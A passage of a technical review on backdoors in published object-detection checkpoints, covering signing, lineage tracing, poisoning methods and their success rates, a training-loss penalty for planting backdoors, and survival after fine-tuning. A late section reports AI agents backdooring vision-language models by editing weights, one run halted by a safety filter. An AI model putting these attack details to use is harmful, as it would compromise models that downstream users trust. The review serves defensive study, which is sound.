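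Adoption figures for model signing exist for particular catalogues but not for public hubs as a whole. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let users sign their changes but did not show their public keys, so outsiders could hardly verify anything independently. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes checking signatures on download as still a manual step.

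An AI bill of materials lists a product's models, with details such as their datasets and licences. CycloneDX, one of the two main formats alongside SPDX, is now an official standard, ECMA-424. AI bills of materials seem to be in limited use. Anchore, which sells tools for managing such lists, claims in *Open source AI models* that most software bills of materials leave models out entirely. Mikhalev's *AI-BOM at Admission* (2026) demonstrates a server cluster that read a model's bill of materials and blocked the model because of its licence, even though the signature was valid. A similar rule could block a checkpoint known to be tampered with. The tampering has to be discovered some other way, but an owner can then use bills of materials to look up which products contain the file.

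### Finding the descendants of a tampered checkpoint

Investigators who find a backdoor in a published COCO checkpoint may want to warn everyone who built on it. They can use the file's hash to find exact copies but not fine-tuned detectors, because changing even one weight changes the hash. If a team froze a layer during fine-tuning, its weights stay the same, so a hash of that layer alone can still match. But the match may only indicate a shared ancestor, since detectors from different publishers can contain the same frozen layers from an ImageNet backbone.

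The next step is to check which parent model the developer declared. Hugging Face has a field for this, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that it is optional and unverified. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models had a parent listed. The text of the model card sometimes provides the missing name. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that extracts model names from the card, and the correct parent was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The share would probably be lower for poorly documented models, since every test case had a known parent.

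For the rest, investigators can compare weights. Two networks trained from different random starting points have largely unrelated weights, even if they share the same design, while fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compare weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived language models in its test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

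*Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) reports the most relevant test for detectors. Yu and Wang fine-tuned the official DETR checkpoint on photographs without animals to make eight parent models, then trained these further on animals and kept 56 of the resulting child models. Their method compares a child's weights and early-layer features with those of each candidate parent. A small network trained on known parent-child pairs picks the best match.

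The procedure identified the right parent checkpoint 99.3% of the time. For DETR models that outline objects instead of drawing boxes, it was right only 37.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. All eight candidates in that test came from one checkpoint, so telling them apart was harder than telling that checkpoint from an unrelated one. Accuracy on image classifiers also fell when fine-tuning used larger steps or ran for longer.

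A real search must also handle models whose parent is not on the list. Yu and Wang tested this with image classifiers by removing one of seven parents from the list. Their method correctly classified over 99% of that parent's children as having no listed parent. But overall accuracy on one of the two datasets was only 82.1%, so the errors fell mainly on children whose parents were still listed. In a recall, some of those children could be affected products whose users are never warned.

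Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, used both weights and behaviour to test whether one model descends from another. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's, add the weights the parent's training started from, and treat the result as a third network. If the child descends from the parent, the responses of the child and this third network should together account for the parent's. On image classifiers, the method found 98% to 100% of descendants, even when the researchers deleted a tenth of the parent's weights before fine-tuning, and wrongly flagged at most 3% of unrelated models. It needs the parent's starting weights, which a publisher may not have kept.

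Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms in a large search. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 detectors of the same design, and 100 of them descend from the tampered checkpoint. A method that finds 99% of descendants and wrongly flags 2% of the others would return 99 real descendants and 198 false alarms. That may be acceptable in a recall, where missing a descendant is usually worse than making an unnecessary check. Bin Adil and Aamir, by contrast, consider a false accusation the worst error, so they set their tool to give no verdict in doubtful cases. Investigators using it for a recall should also follow up those cases.

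Weight comparison does not detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new network to imitate an old one's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports lineage scores of at least 0.855 for fine-tuned or pruned versions of a language model, but about 0.002 for distilled ones. Someone can also defeat these methods by altering the weights to hide a model's origin.

Many products don't expose their weights, but researchers can still test a language model's origin from its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the finding that a fine-tuned model's answers often stay close to its parent's. This is harder with vision models, whose possible outputs change with the task. The helmet detector has two classes and its COCO parent has 80, so little of their output can be compared directly. Shang and colleagues tested two older methods that identify a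 classifier by its answers on borderline images. The methods found only 11% to 22% of descendants fine-tuned on a new task, and flagged unrelated models nearly as often.

For a closed product, investigators may have to ask the manufacturer which checkpoint it used. If they know the trigger for a backdoored checkpoint, they can also show that trigger to the product's camera. If the detector made the error the attacker intended, that would be strong evidence that it was built from that checkpoint. A normal result would not rule this out, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor.

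## How backdoors are planted in detectors and how well they work

The harm a backdoored checkpoint can do depends largely on what the attacker controlled during training. An attacker who can only alter the training images and labels cannot check the result, because somebody else trains the model. An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss function, test the backdoor and publish only a version that works.

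Papers from 2022 and 2023 reported high success rates for attacks that altered only data. Tests published in January 2026 found that several of these attacks were weaker than reported. The early papers had counted a misclassification as a success even when the correct box was still in the output, and some had measured disappearance in ways that favoured the attack.

### False labels

A detector is trained to reproduce the labels in its training data, whether or not they are correct. In 2022, Chan and colleagues used this for all four attack goals they defined in *BadDet*. They pasted a small chessboard pattern into some of the training images, changed the labels to match the error they wanted, and left the rest of the training the same. The table gives their results on COCO, with "person" as the attacker's chosen class.

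| Goal | Change to the labels | Images altered | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A "person" box added around the pattern | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | Objects with the pattern relabelled "person", boxes unchanged | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | Every object in the image relabelled "person" | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
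| Object disappearance | Boxes deleted for people with the pattern | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% |

Generation worked best on both detectors. The detector only has to memorize the chessboard, which looks the same every time. For disappearance, the pattern has to cancel out the features of a real person, which vary from image to image. To check that the pattern was not simply covering people up, Chan and colleagues also pasted it onto people in images given to detectors trained on clean data. Fewer than 5% of the people disappeared from the output.

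Regional misclassification worked better on PASCAL VOC than on COCO, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.2% on Faster R-CNN. Chan and colleagues attribute the lower COCO figure to that dataset's many small objects, which are hard to detect with or without a trigger. Global misclassification is harder than regional misclassification because one pattern in the corner of the image has to affect objects far from it.

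The attack's success also depends on which class the attacker targets. When Chan and colleagues switched from people to sheep on PASCAL VOC, the generation attack still succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the disappearance attack's success rate fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. Only about 1% of the images could be used to teach the detector to ignore sheep. An attacker using COCO to hide stop signs might face the same shortage, since stop signs appear in far fewer of its images than people do.

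These attacks also require a lot of tampering. Altering 10% to 30% of COCO's training images means changing roughly 12,000 to 35,000 of them. A script can do that quickly, but a publisher who checked 100 random images would expect to find 10 to 30 with a chessboard in them. The publisher might miss a fainter pattern, and Chan and colleagues found that an almost invisible chessboard worked nearly as well for generation and both kinds of misclassification.

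### Correct labels and altered images

A careful inspector could also notice the false labels, such as a person without a box or a box around empty road. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) avoided this with a clean-label attack, which changes only the images.

Their disappearance attack works because a detector must learn which parts of an image are background. They scattered patches of random noise over the background of training images, away from any labelled object. Training lowers the detector's object score in those places, so the detector learns to associate the patch with background. When the patch later appears on an object, the score drops there too, and the detector misses the object. This works for objects of any class, whereas Chan and colleagues' version hides objects of only one chosen class.

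The generation attack put the patch on real hair dryers, the class the attacker wanted the detector to report. Hair dryers appear in only 0.16% of COCO's training images, or about 190. The detector learned to associate the patch with hair dryers and then reported one wherever it detected the patch.

| Detector | mAP without backdoor | mAP with disappearance backdoor | Images altered for disappearance | ASR, disappearance | ASR, generation |
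|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| DETR | 39.9 | 39.1 | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 40.1 | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |

The generation results are more worrying. About 190 altered images, all correctly labelled, were enough for an ASR above 90% on four quite different detectors. Someone inspecting a hundred random images would probably not see any of the altered ones.

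The disappearance attack is much easier to notice. For DETR and Faster R-CNN, Cheng and colleagues added five patches of noise to every training image. The labels were correct, but anyone who opened the dataset would have seen the noise. On YOLOv3, altering only 5% of the images gave an attack success rate of 92.6%, but altering 1% gave 43.9%.

Cheng and colleagues tested disappearance only on objects that the detector had found without the patch and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. These sensible precautions help avoid counting objects that the patch merely covers. On detectors without a backdoor, the patch made at most 6.6% of such objects disappear. But with their usual 30-pixel patch, the size rule limits the test to objects at least 150 pixels wide and tall, which would exclude a pedestrian some way down the road.

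The backdoor also worked on images unlike those in COCO. Cheng and colleagues ran the COCO-trained detector on BDD100K, a dataset of street scenes filmed from cars, and measured an attack success rate of 97.5% for the disappearance attack and 91.2% for the generation attack. They also planted both attacks in one detector, each with its own trigger, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

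A pattern pasted into an image file is always sharp, flat and evenly lit. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether an ordinary object in front of a real camera could serve as a trigger instead. They bought a blue cartoon-bear T-shirt for about $3.50 and photographed volunteers wearing it. In about 500 of these photographs, they labelled everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They then trained detectors on PASCAL VOC with these photographs added, making up about 3% of the training set.

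The test used phone videos shot in rooms, in a corridor, outdoors, at the entrance to an underground car park and on a busy basketball court. On average across the main set of videos, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 97.9% of frames and CenterNet, another one-stage detector, in 99.0%. People wearing the same shirt in other colours were still detected, as was the wearer after turning round and hiding the bear. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

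The first version of the YOLOv3 backdoor had an average ASR of 85.9%, which rose to 97.9% after Ma and colleagues added 50 photographs taken in poor light or from far away. An attacker who wants a physical trigger to work reliably therefore needs photographs of the actual object in conditions like those where it will appear.

The same photographs mostly failed on Faster R-CNN. The average ASR was 14.3%, raised by two videos from the car park entrance, where it was above 80%. It averaged about 4% across the other videos.

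Ma and colleagues blame the way Faster R-CNN trains its region proposal network. The network has thousands of anchors per image but learns from a sample of only 256. The person in the blue shirt has no label, so anchors on that person count as background, as do anchors on walls, floors and trees. Few of the anchors on the person end up in the sample, so training does little to make the detector ignore the shirt. YOLO's training, by contrast, adjusts the object score in every grid cell.

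Two changes to the training procedure solved the problem, though an attacker who supplies only data cannot make them. The first trained the proposal network with anchors on the wearer as examples of background. The second added a loss term that pushed the backbone to produce similar features for the wearer and for a plain grey block in the same place. The average ASR rose to 94.0%, and mAP on clean images was almost identical to that of a detector trained without the backdoor (79.78 against 79.81).

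This seems to conflict with the 80% disappearance rate that Chan and colleagues got on Faster R-CNN from altered data alone, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Chan and colleagues altered 20% of the images instead of 3%, and tested with an identical digital pattern instead of a shirt that creases and turns. Neither paper tests these differences separately.

### What the re-tests found

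For *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues re-ran several of the earlier attacks on COCO under the same conditions. They used Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchors) and DINO (a 2022 successor to DETR, unrelated to the image backbone of the same name). Their trigger was a blue square that scaled with the object it was on. They placed it on one object at a time so that it could not affect the results for other objects.

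The misclassification attack from *BadDet* had an ASR above 99% on all three detectors, but ASR alone overstates its success because the detectors often output the correct class as well. The TDR was 44.7% on Faster R-CNN, 58.3% on DINO and 75.9% on FCOS, so about three quarters of the attacked objects on FCOS still had a correct box.

Dunnett and colleagues saw the same problem in photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger attached. They trained a separate Faster R-CNN on altered data for each of three trigger positions. On average, these detectors reported the attacker's class for 94.1% of the signs and the correct class for 99.0% of them, so the backdoors added a false detection to most signs without removing the true one.

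The ASR in these tests is far higher than the 62.8% that Chan and colleagues reported for Faster R-CNN on COCO. Part of the gap may be because Dunnett and colleagues left out objects on which the trigger would have been less than four pixels wide, while the original test included many small objects. The TDR is therefore more useful here, since it shows what happened to the correct label on the objects for which the attack appeared to succeed.

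In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to miss objects by putting a white patch on randomly chosen objects and shrinking their labelled boxes to zero width and height. They argued that an inspector would take the missing boxes for ordinary mistakes, since human labellers often overlook objects in crowded scenes. With 5% of the data altered, a Faster R-CNN scored 10.6 mAP on images with the patch, compared with 35.2 for a detector without the backdoor on the same images. Its mAP on clean images fell only from 37.4 to 36.9.

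However, a low mAP does not prove that objects have disappeared, because false, duplicate and badly placed boxes also lower it. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on Faster R-CNN, only 44.4% of the objects vanished, even though mAP on triggered images fell to 3.75. They found many duplicate detections and stray boxes near the objects, and suspect that the zero-size labels caused them.

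The success of the clean-label disappearance attack depended heavily on trigger size. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with a patch of one fixed size, but a sticker on a real sign takes up more pixels as a car approaches. The next table compares the same backdoored detectors' results with a fixed trigger and with one scaled to the object.

| Detector | ASR, fixed trigger size | ASR, trigger scaled to the object |
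|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| FCOS | 56.0% | 33.4% |
| DINO | 50.7% | 32.2% |

Training with patches of random sizes made the attack less sensitive to scale. The attack success rate with a scaled trigger rose to 61.9% on Faster R-CNN and 79.9% on DINO. But DINO's mAP on clean images fell from 50.4 to 38.5, which a publisher would notice.

DINO was also the exception for Luo and colleagues' attack, which made 97.9% of objects vanish on that detector, slightly more than Dunnett and colleagues' own method, but only 28.7% on FCOS. DINO's mAP on clean images again dropped sharply, to 41.6. A publisher who trained DINO on the altered data and expected a score around 50 would probably look for the cause and might find the patches.

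The exception did not hold on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of labelled street photographs, where the attack removed only 28.0% of signs from DINO's output when the trigger was in a fixed position. A variant that deleted the boxes instead of shrinking them removed 94.4% and lowered mAP by only three points. A data poisoner can thus sometimes make objects disappear, but success depends on small details of the method and dataset, and the poisoner can't check whether the attack worked because they have no access to the training run.

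Dunnett and colleagues raised the share of altered data in steps, in some cases to 100%, but disappearance attacks that relied only on altered data improved little unless accuracy on clean images fell sharply. Most of the boxes a detector considers during training are background, so the few that cover triggered objects have little influence on the weights.

### Adding a penalty to the training

Dunnett and colleagues' own attack assumes that the attacker controls the training. Besides altering the data, the attacker adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector recognizes an object that carries the trigger:

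penalty = Σ −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

The sum covers every predicted box that closely overlaps an object with the trigger. For each box, z is the detector's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a cut-off, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A box adds only 0.02 to the penalty when its score is 4 below the cut-off, 0.69 when it is at the cut-off, and 4.02 when it is 4 above. Training therefore lowers the true-class score until it is well below the cut-off, and changes it little after that. Faster R-CNN needs a slightly different version, because a higher score for one class makes the others less likely.

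The penalty only suppresses the correct answer, and the altered labels determine what replaces it. The detector learns to misclassify the object if the labels assign it another class, and to miss it if they leave it out. Objects without the trigger add nothing to the penalty, which helps explain why accuracy on ordinary images usually changes little.

| Detector | mAP without backdoor | Disappearance: mAP | Disappearance: ASR | Misclassification: mAP | Misclassification: ASR | Misclassification: TDR |
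|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 38.0 | 97.0% | 38.2 | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.1 | 98.5% | 36.2 | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.4 | 97.6% | 44.7 | 97.3% | 1.5% |

Each of the three detectors still assigned the correct class to only about 2% to 3% of the attacked objects. Dunnett and colleagues achieved this by further training ordinary published checkpoints, as someone preparing a lookalike upload would, so an attacker does not have to train a detector from scratch.

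The backdoor lowered mAP by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but by about six for DINO. A user who downloads a supposedly official DINO checkpoint can run it on COCO's validation images, and a score of 44 instead of 50 would be a good reason to reject the file. This check is less useful for a new model with no established score, because the publisher can advertise 44 as the normal result. The drop can also be smaller, as on the traffic sign dataset, where the misclassification backdoor lowered DINO's mAP by only 2.3 points with the trigger in a fixed position.

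Physical triggers worked less often than digital ones. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors with digitally added squares and then tested them on the photographs of real signs. The disappearance rate fell from 93–98% in the digital test to 60–85%, depending on the detector. Ma and colleagues reached 94% with Faster R-CNN, but they had trained on photographs of the actual T-shirt. A publisher who wanted a reliable physical trigger could do the same.

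YOLOv5 behaved differently from the other detectors. Dunnett and colleagues tested it only on traffic signs, where altered data alone gave an ASR of 96.6% and a TDR of 3.1% for misclassification. Adding their penalty made the attack slightly worse. They think this is because YOLOv5's ordinary loss already penalizes even a modest score for a class that is not in the label, so the extra penalty duplicates it. Altered data alone also brought DINO close to a full replacement on traffic signs, with a TDR of 5.8%, but its TDR on COCO was 58.3%. YOLOv5's result might change just as much on COCO.

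### Triggers seen from several angles

A trigger such as a cup can appear at any angle, distance and position in the image, while a sticker on a sign usually faces the camera. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation for DETR, using a mug photographed from several sides as the trigger. The attacker is a malicious model provider with full control over the training.

They first trained a DETR with a 50-pixel trigger that was always in the top left corner. The attack worked 87% of the time when the trigger had the same size and position at test time. When they shrank the trigger to 10 pixels, the success rate fell below 10%. This agrees with what Dunnett and colleagues found about trigger size on other detectors.

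For their own attack, Liu and colleagues varied the mug's angle, size and position throughout training. To test it, they moved the mug across each test image in steps of 50 pixels, using a random view at each position, and averaged the attack success rate over all positions. For comparison, they ran the same test with a trigger trained in one fixed place, as in *BadNets*.

| Goal | Fixed-place trigger: ASR in its usual place | Fixed-place trigger: average over positions | Mug: ASR in the top left corner | Mug: average over positions |
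|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Global misclassification | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Object disappearance | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |

In 2022, a single pattern changed the predicted classes of about half of the objects in COCO images. A later global misclassification attack changed more than 80% with a mug placed almost anywhere in the picture. That attack reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 72.2 to 70.2 mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

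There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Liu and colleagues pasted the mug into the images digitally, so the test covers different views of the object but not real lighting, blur or a hand partly covering it. It is also unclear how far the figures apply to COCO. Liu and colleagues name COCO as their dataset, but their example detections use the class names "aeroplane" and "motorbike", which belong to PASCAL VOC. Their clean DETR also scores 53.8 mAP over the usual range of thresholds, far above the 39.9 that Cheng and colleagues measured for DETR on COCO. The comparison between fixed and varied triggers still holds, because both used the same set-up.

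### Backdoors without a training run

All the attacks described so far require training the model on altered images. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *TrojanMaxxing* that AI agents can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. They had two of Anthropic's Claude models do this to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text.

On models that screen images for harmful content, the trigger made the model rate an image as safe in 93% to 100% of cases. On models that read text in images, it made the model output the attacker's chosen text in 78% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. AI fees were less than $30 per model. A safety filter on the agent stopped one run before it finished.

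The experiments did not include an object detector, so they don't show that the approach would work on a COCO checkpoint. The edit could be harder to make in a detector, because the backdoor has to suppress or change many overlapping boxes. The triggers were also pixel changes too slight for a person to see. An attacker can add these to an image uploaded to a website, but would struggle to reproduce them on a sign in front of a camera.

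The finding still matters for anyone who downloads weights, because the method lowers the skill and effort needed to tamper with a clean model and upload it again. The edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. A file hash would reveal even that, but the two models would look nearly identical in a comparison of overall similarity. The same technology may also help defenders. When Dabholkar and colleagues had an agent inspect weights for tampering, it flagged every backdoored model in their tests and none of the clean ones.

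### Data poisoners and malicious publishers

The evidence supports different conclusions for the four attack goals.

| Goal | Altered data alone | Control of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Works on YOLOv3, YOLOv8, DETR and Faster R-CNN, with an ASR above 90% | Not needed, but makes the trigger work from varied angles and positions |
| Regional misclassification | Adds the false class but often leaves the correct one; replaces it reliably only on some detectors and datasets | Replaces the correct class on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO |
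| Global misclassification | Changes about half of the objects on COCO | Changes over 80% on DETR, though perhaps not on COCO |
| Object disappearance | High in early tests on YOLO; unreliable on FCOS and Faster R-CNN; costly on DINO | Removes about 97% to 98% of objects on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO |

If a user trusts the publisher but knows nothing about the training data, the most plausible threat is a backdoor that makes the detector report false objects. This kind of backdoor requires the fewest altered images and works on every kind of detector researchers have tried. But a false object is easier to notice than a missing one, since it appears on the screen or in the log.

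If the publisher is unknown, or somebody else has re-uploaded the file, all four attacks are realistic. The publisher can alter as many images as necessary, because nobody else sees them, and can try different versions until one has both a strong backdoor and a normal mAP. A data poisoner gets only one attempt, and the training run may use a different detector from the one the poisoner expected.

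The risk is least certain for current YOLO models, which have the most users. None of these experiments used YOLO11 or YOLO26, and Dunnett and colleagues did not test any YOLO model on COCO. The older YOLO models tested were among the easiest to attack through data alone, both in Cheng and colleagues' disappearance tests and in the traffic sign experiments. Until somebody repeats the tests on current models, it would be unwise to assume that an honest publisher rules out a hidden misclassification or disappearance attack in a YOLO checkpoint.

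## What survives fine-tuning on clean data

The success rates so far are for backdoored detectors as an attacker would publish them. The danger to a product depends on how much of the backdoor remains after a team fine-tunes the checkpoint on its own clean images.

Three published experiments fine-tuned a backdoored detector on a different, clean dataset. Backdoors that make the detector report nonexistent objects or miss real ones mostly survived. Backdoors that change an object's class rarely still produced the attacker's chosen class, although the trigger still did a lot of damage. All three experiments kept the attacked class in the new task, so they do not show what happens when the new task omits it, as it would for a team that only wants to detect helmets.

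### From poisoned COCO to clean PASCAL VOC

Chan and colleagues came closest to reproducing the situation of someone who downloads a COCO checkpoint. They took Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on clean images from PASCAL VOC. Their initial learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was lower than in the original training. COCO contains all 20 VOC classes, including "person", the class the attacker had targeted. After fine-tuning, they added the trigger to VOC test images and measured the ASR.

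The table compares the results with the same attack's ASR on COCO before fine-tuning, and with the ASR Chan and colleagues got when they planted the backdoor directly in a detector trained on VOC.

| Goal | Detector | ASR before, on COCO | ASR after, on VOC | Share retained | ASR if planted directly on VOC | ASR after, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 93.8% | 98% | 98.1% | 96% |
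| Object generation | YOLOv3 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 96% | 98.3% | 94% |
| Object disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 80.0% | 63.0% | 79% | 67.3% | 94% |
| Object disappearance | YOLOv3 | 57.4% | 50.9% | 89% | 55.3% | 92% |
| Regional misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 62.8% | 18.1% | 29% | 88.2% | 21% |
| Regional misclassification | YOLOv3 | 59.4% | 17.6% | 30% | 75.7% | 23% |
| Global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 47.4% | 13.9% | 29% | 61.5% | 23% |
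| Global misclassification | YOLOv3 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 30% | 75.7% | 19% |

The "share retained" column needs care because the figures before and after fine-tuning come from different test sets. Some attacks are easier on VOC and others on COCO, whatever fine-tuning does. The last column avoids this problem by comparing results on VOC only, though it compares two separately trained detectors. It makes the contrast sharper. The inherited disappearance backdoor worked over 90% as often as one planted directly, while the inherited misclassification backdoors worked only about a fifth as often. (The 75.7% for global misclassification on YOLOv3 may be a copying error, since it is identical to the regional figure and the paper describes global attacks as weaker. The conclusion does not depend on it.)

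The amount of clean data does not explain this difference, because the disappearance backdoor survived much more of it than the misclassification backdoors did. For disappearance, Chan and colleagues fine-tuned on the 2007 and 2012 editions of VOC together, which have about 16,500 training images. For the other goals, they used only the 2007 edition, which has about 5,000.

Starting from the tampered COCO checkpoint still brought the usual benefit of pretraining, so a user would have had no reason to complain about accuracy. The Faster R-CNN that inherited the generation backdoor reached 75.6 mAP on clean VOC images, compared with 69.6 for the one that Chan and colleagues trained on poisoned VOC images without the COCO stage.

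### The damage that a low ASR hides

The 14% ASR for global misclassification may understate the attack's effect, because it counts only objects that the detector labels "person" with a confidence above 0.5. Chan and colleagues also measured how well the detectors found the true classes when the trigger was present.

| Inherited backdoor | Detector | mAP without trigger | mAP with trigger, true labels |
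|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 72.5 | 41.8 |
| Regional misclassification | YOLOv3 | 80.1 | 46.1 |
| Global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 75.6 | 47.7 |
| Global misclassification | YOLOv3 | 81.2 | 44.6 |

Accuracy fell by 28 to 37 points, far more than expected if the trigger affected only one object in seven. The detector must have missed the other affected objects, assigned them some other class or detected them with less confidence. In the global attack, the trigger was a single chessboard, 49 pixels wide, in the top left corner of the image, so it cannot have caused much of the drop by covering objects.

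As with the Swedish traffic signs in *BadNets*, the trigger still caused errors, but the attacker could no longer choose which ones. After fine-tuning, an attacker may therefore still be able to make the detector malfunction, but may not be able to make it label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

### Why the attacker's chosen class fades

Chan and colleagues attribute their results to what each attack relies on. Generation relies on a memorized pattern and disappearance on the features of a person, and these are much the same in COCO and VOC. Misclassification, they argue, relies on the trigger together with the features of the original object, and those features may differ between the two datasets even when the class has the same name.

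In VOC, the "tv" class also covers computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate laptop class. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of "tv" objects as "person", compared with 38% of cars.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The poisoned COCO images had taught the detector to call any object with the trigger a person, including laptops, so it should still do this for a laptop that VOC labels "tv". The car class also means much the same thing in both datasets, yet most cars with the trigger did not become "person".

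Another possible cause is the new class layer. A detector that moves from 80 classes to 20 normally gets a new class layer, which learns to tell a car from a person using clean images. In a generation attack, the copied layers may turn the trigger into features that look like a person's, and any class layer that can recognize people will then output "person". When the trigger sits on a car, the features may contain evidence for both classes. The old class layer had learned from thousands of poisoned images to output "person" in such cases, but the new one has not.

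This would also explain why accuracy still fell so much, since mixed features could cause errors in the new layer without making it predict "person". Chan and colleagues did not test this idea. One test would be to fine-tune the same checkpoint twice, once with its original class layer and once with a new one.

### A larger set of clean images

Cheng and colleagues used more clean data, and their backdoors faded even less. They took a COCO-trained detector containing their clean-label backdoors and fine-tuned it on 21,000 images, combining the VOC training images from both editions with COCO's 5,000 validation images. The ASR stayed near 100% for generation and dropped slightly for disappearance, where it remained above 90%.

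The paper does not name the detector used in this test. It was probably YOLOv3, because only YOLOv3, of the four detectors in the main experiments, had a disappearance ASR above 90%. The result is therefore weak evidence about DETR, where the same attack had an ASR of only 50.7% before fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues included COCO's validation set in the fine-tuning data, which makes the test less like a real change of task. The generation attack makes the detector report a hair dryer, a class in COCO but not in VOC, so adding the COCO images kept the attacked class in the training data. If hair dryers are as rare in the validation set as in the main COCO training set, only about eight of its 5,000 images contain one, but even those provide some training signal for keeping the class. Fine-tuning on VOC alone would have shown what happens when the attacked class is missing.

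The main experiments also used COCO's validation set as the test set. If the fine-tuning experiment did too, the detector was tested on images it had just trained on, and its scores may not fully reflect how it would behave on new ones.

The disappearance backdoor may also have had a higher ASR after fine-tuning than the one in *BadDet* partly because it ties the trigger to background, which every detection task has, instead of to one class. However, the two experiments also differed in their triggers, training data and rules for which objects to count.

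### The blue T-shirt after a change of task

Ma and colleagues went in the opposite direction, from VOC towards COCO. They fine-tuned the CenterNet detector that ignored anyone wearing their blue cartoon-bear T-shirt, as a user might do to add two classes, elephant and stop sign. They kept the VOC images and added 300 COCO samples for each of the 20 existing classes, 89 for elephants and 69 for stop signs. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with the reusable layers frozen, then for another 50 with all layers free to change.

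The average ASR fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, so the backdoor kept about 79% of its original effect. This comparison is cleaner than the COCO-to-VOC one because Ma and colleagues used the same 16 videos before and after fine-tuning. Grouping the videos by the wearer's distance from the camera reveals a clear pattern that the average obscures.

| Videos | Distance from camera | Average ASR before | Average ASR after |
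|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor rooms and rotating camera (4) | Up to 2 m | 100% | 100% |
| Corridor (1) | Up to 5 m | 91.4% | 67.7% |
| Open outdoor area (5) | Up to 7 m | 98.4% | 70.8% |
| Car park entrance (3) | Up to 8 m | 100% | 77.8% |
| Basketball court (3) | 1–10 m | 100% | 67.1% |

Fine-tuning made no difference when the wearer was close to the camera. When the wearer was further away, the detector found them in roughly a quarter to a third of the frames. Lighting also varied between the videos, but the outdoor ones were well lit, so distance is the more likely reason. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the detector's response to the shirt, so that the bear on it still hid the wearer when it appeared large and sharp, but often didn't when it appeared small.

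A single ASR can therefore be misleading in either direction. If the test uses small triggers, the backdoor might seem mostly gone even though it still works every time at a shop entrance or a security gate. Testing with someone standing right in front of the camera might not show any fading.

Ma and colleagues expected longer training to lower the ASR further but did not test this. Their detector was trained on VOC with a backbone from ImageNet, so the result is only indirect evidence about COCO checkpoints.

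### Short runs on the same dataset

Other researchers have tested fine-tuning as a defence by fine-tuning backdoored detectors on clean images from the detectors' original training dataset. Their results also help to explain inheritance.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored Faster R-CNN at its original learning rate on a tenth of the clean test images, about 500 if they used COCO's standard 5,000. After fine-tuning, the detector's mAP on triggered images was still below 15. In their main results, the backdoored detector scored 10.6 on triggered images and a clean one scored 35.2, so fine-tuning restored less than a fifth of the accuracy that the trigger took away. As with their original results, a low mAP does not prove that the objects disappeared.

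*Detector Collapse* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a detector either produce a flood of false boxes or miss real objects. In YOLOv5 on COCO, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean test images at the original learning rate, and mAP on triggered images stayed below 13. The paper attributes this to the clean images having too few features that resemble the trigger, so fine-tuning on them can correct only part of the backdoor.

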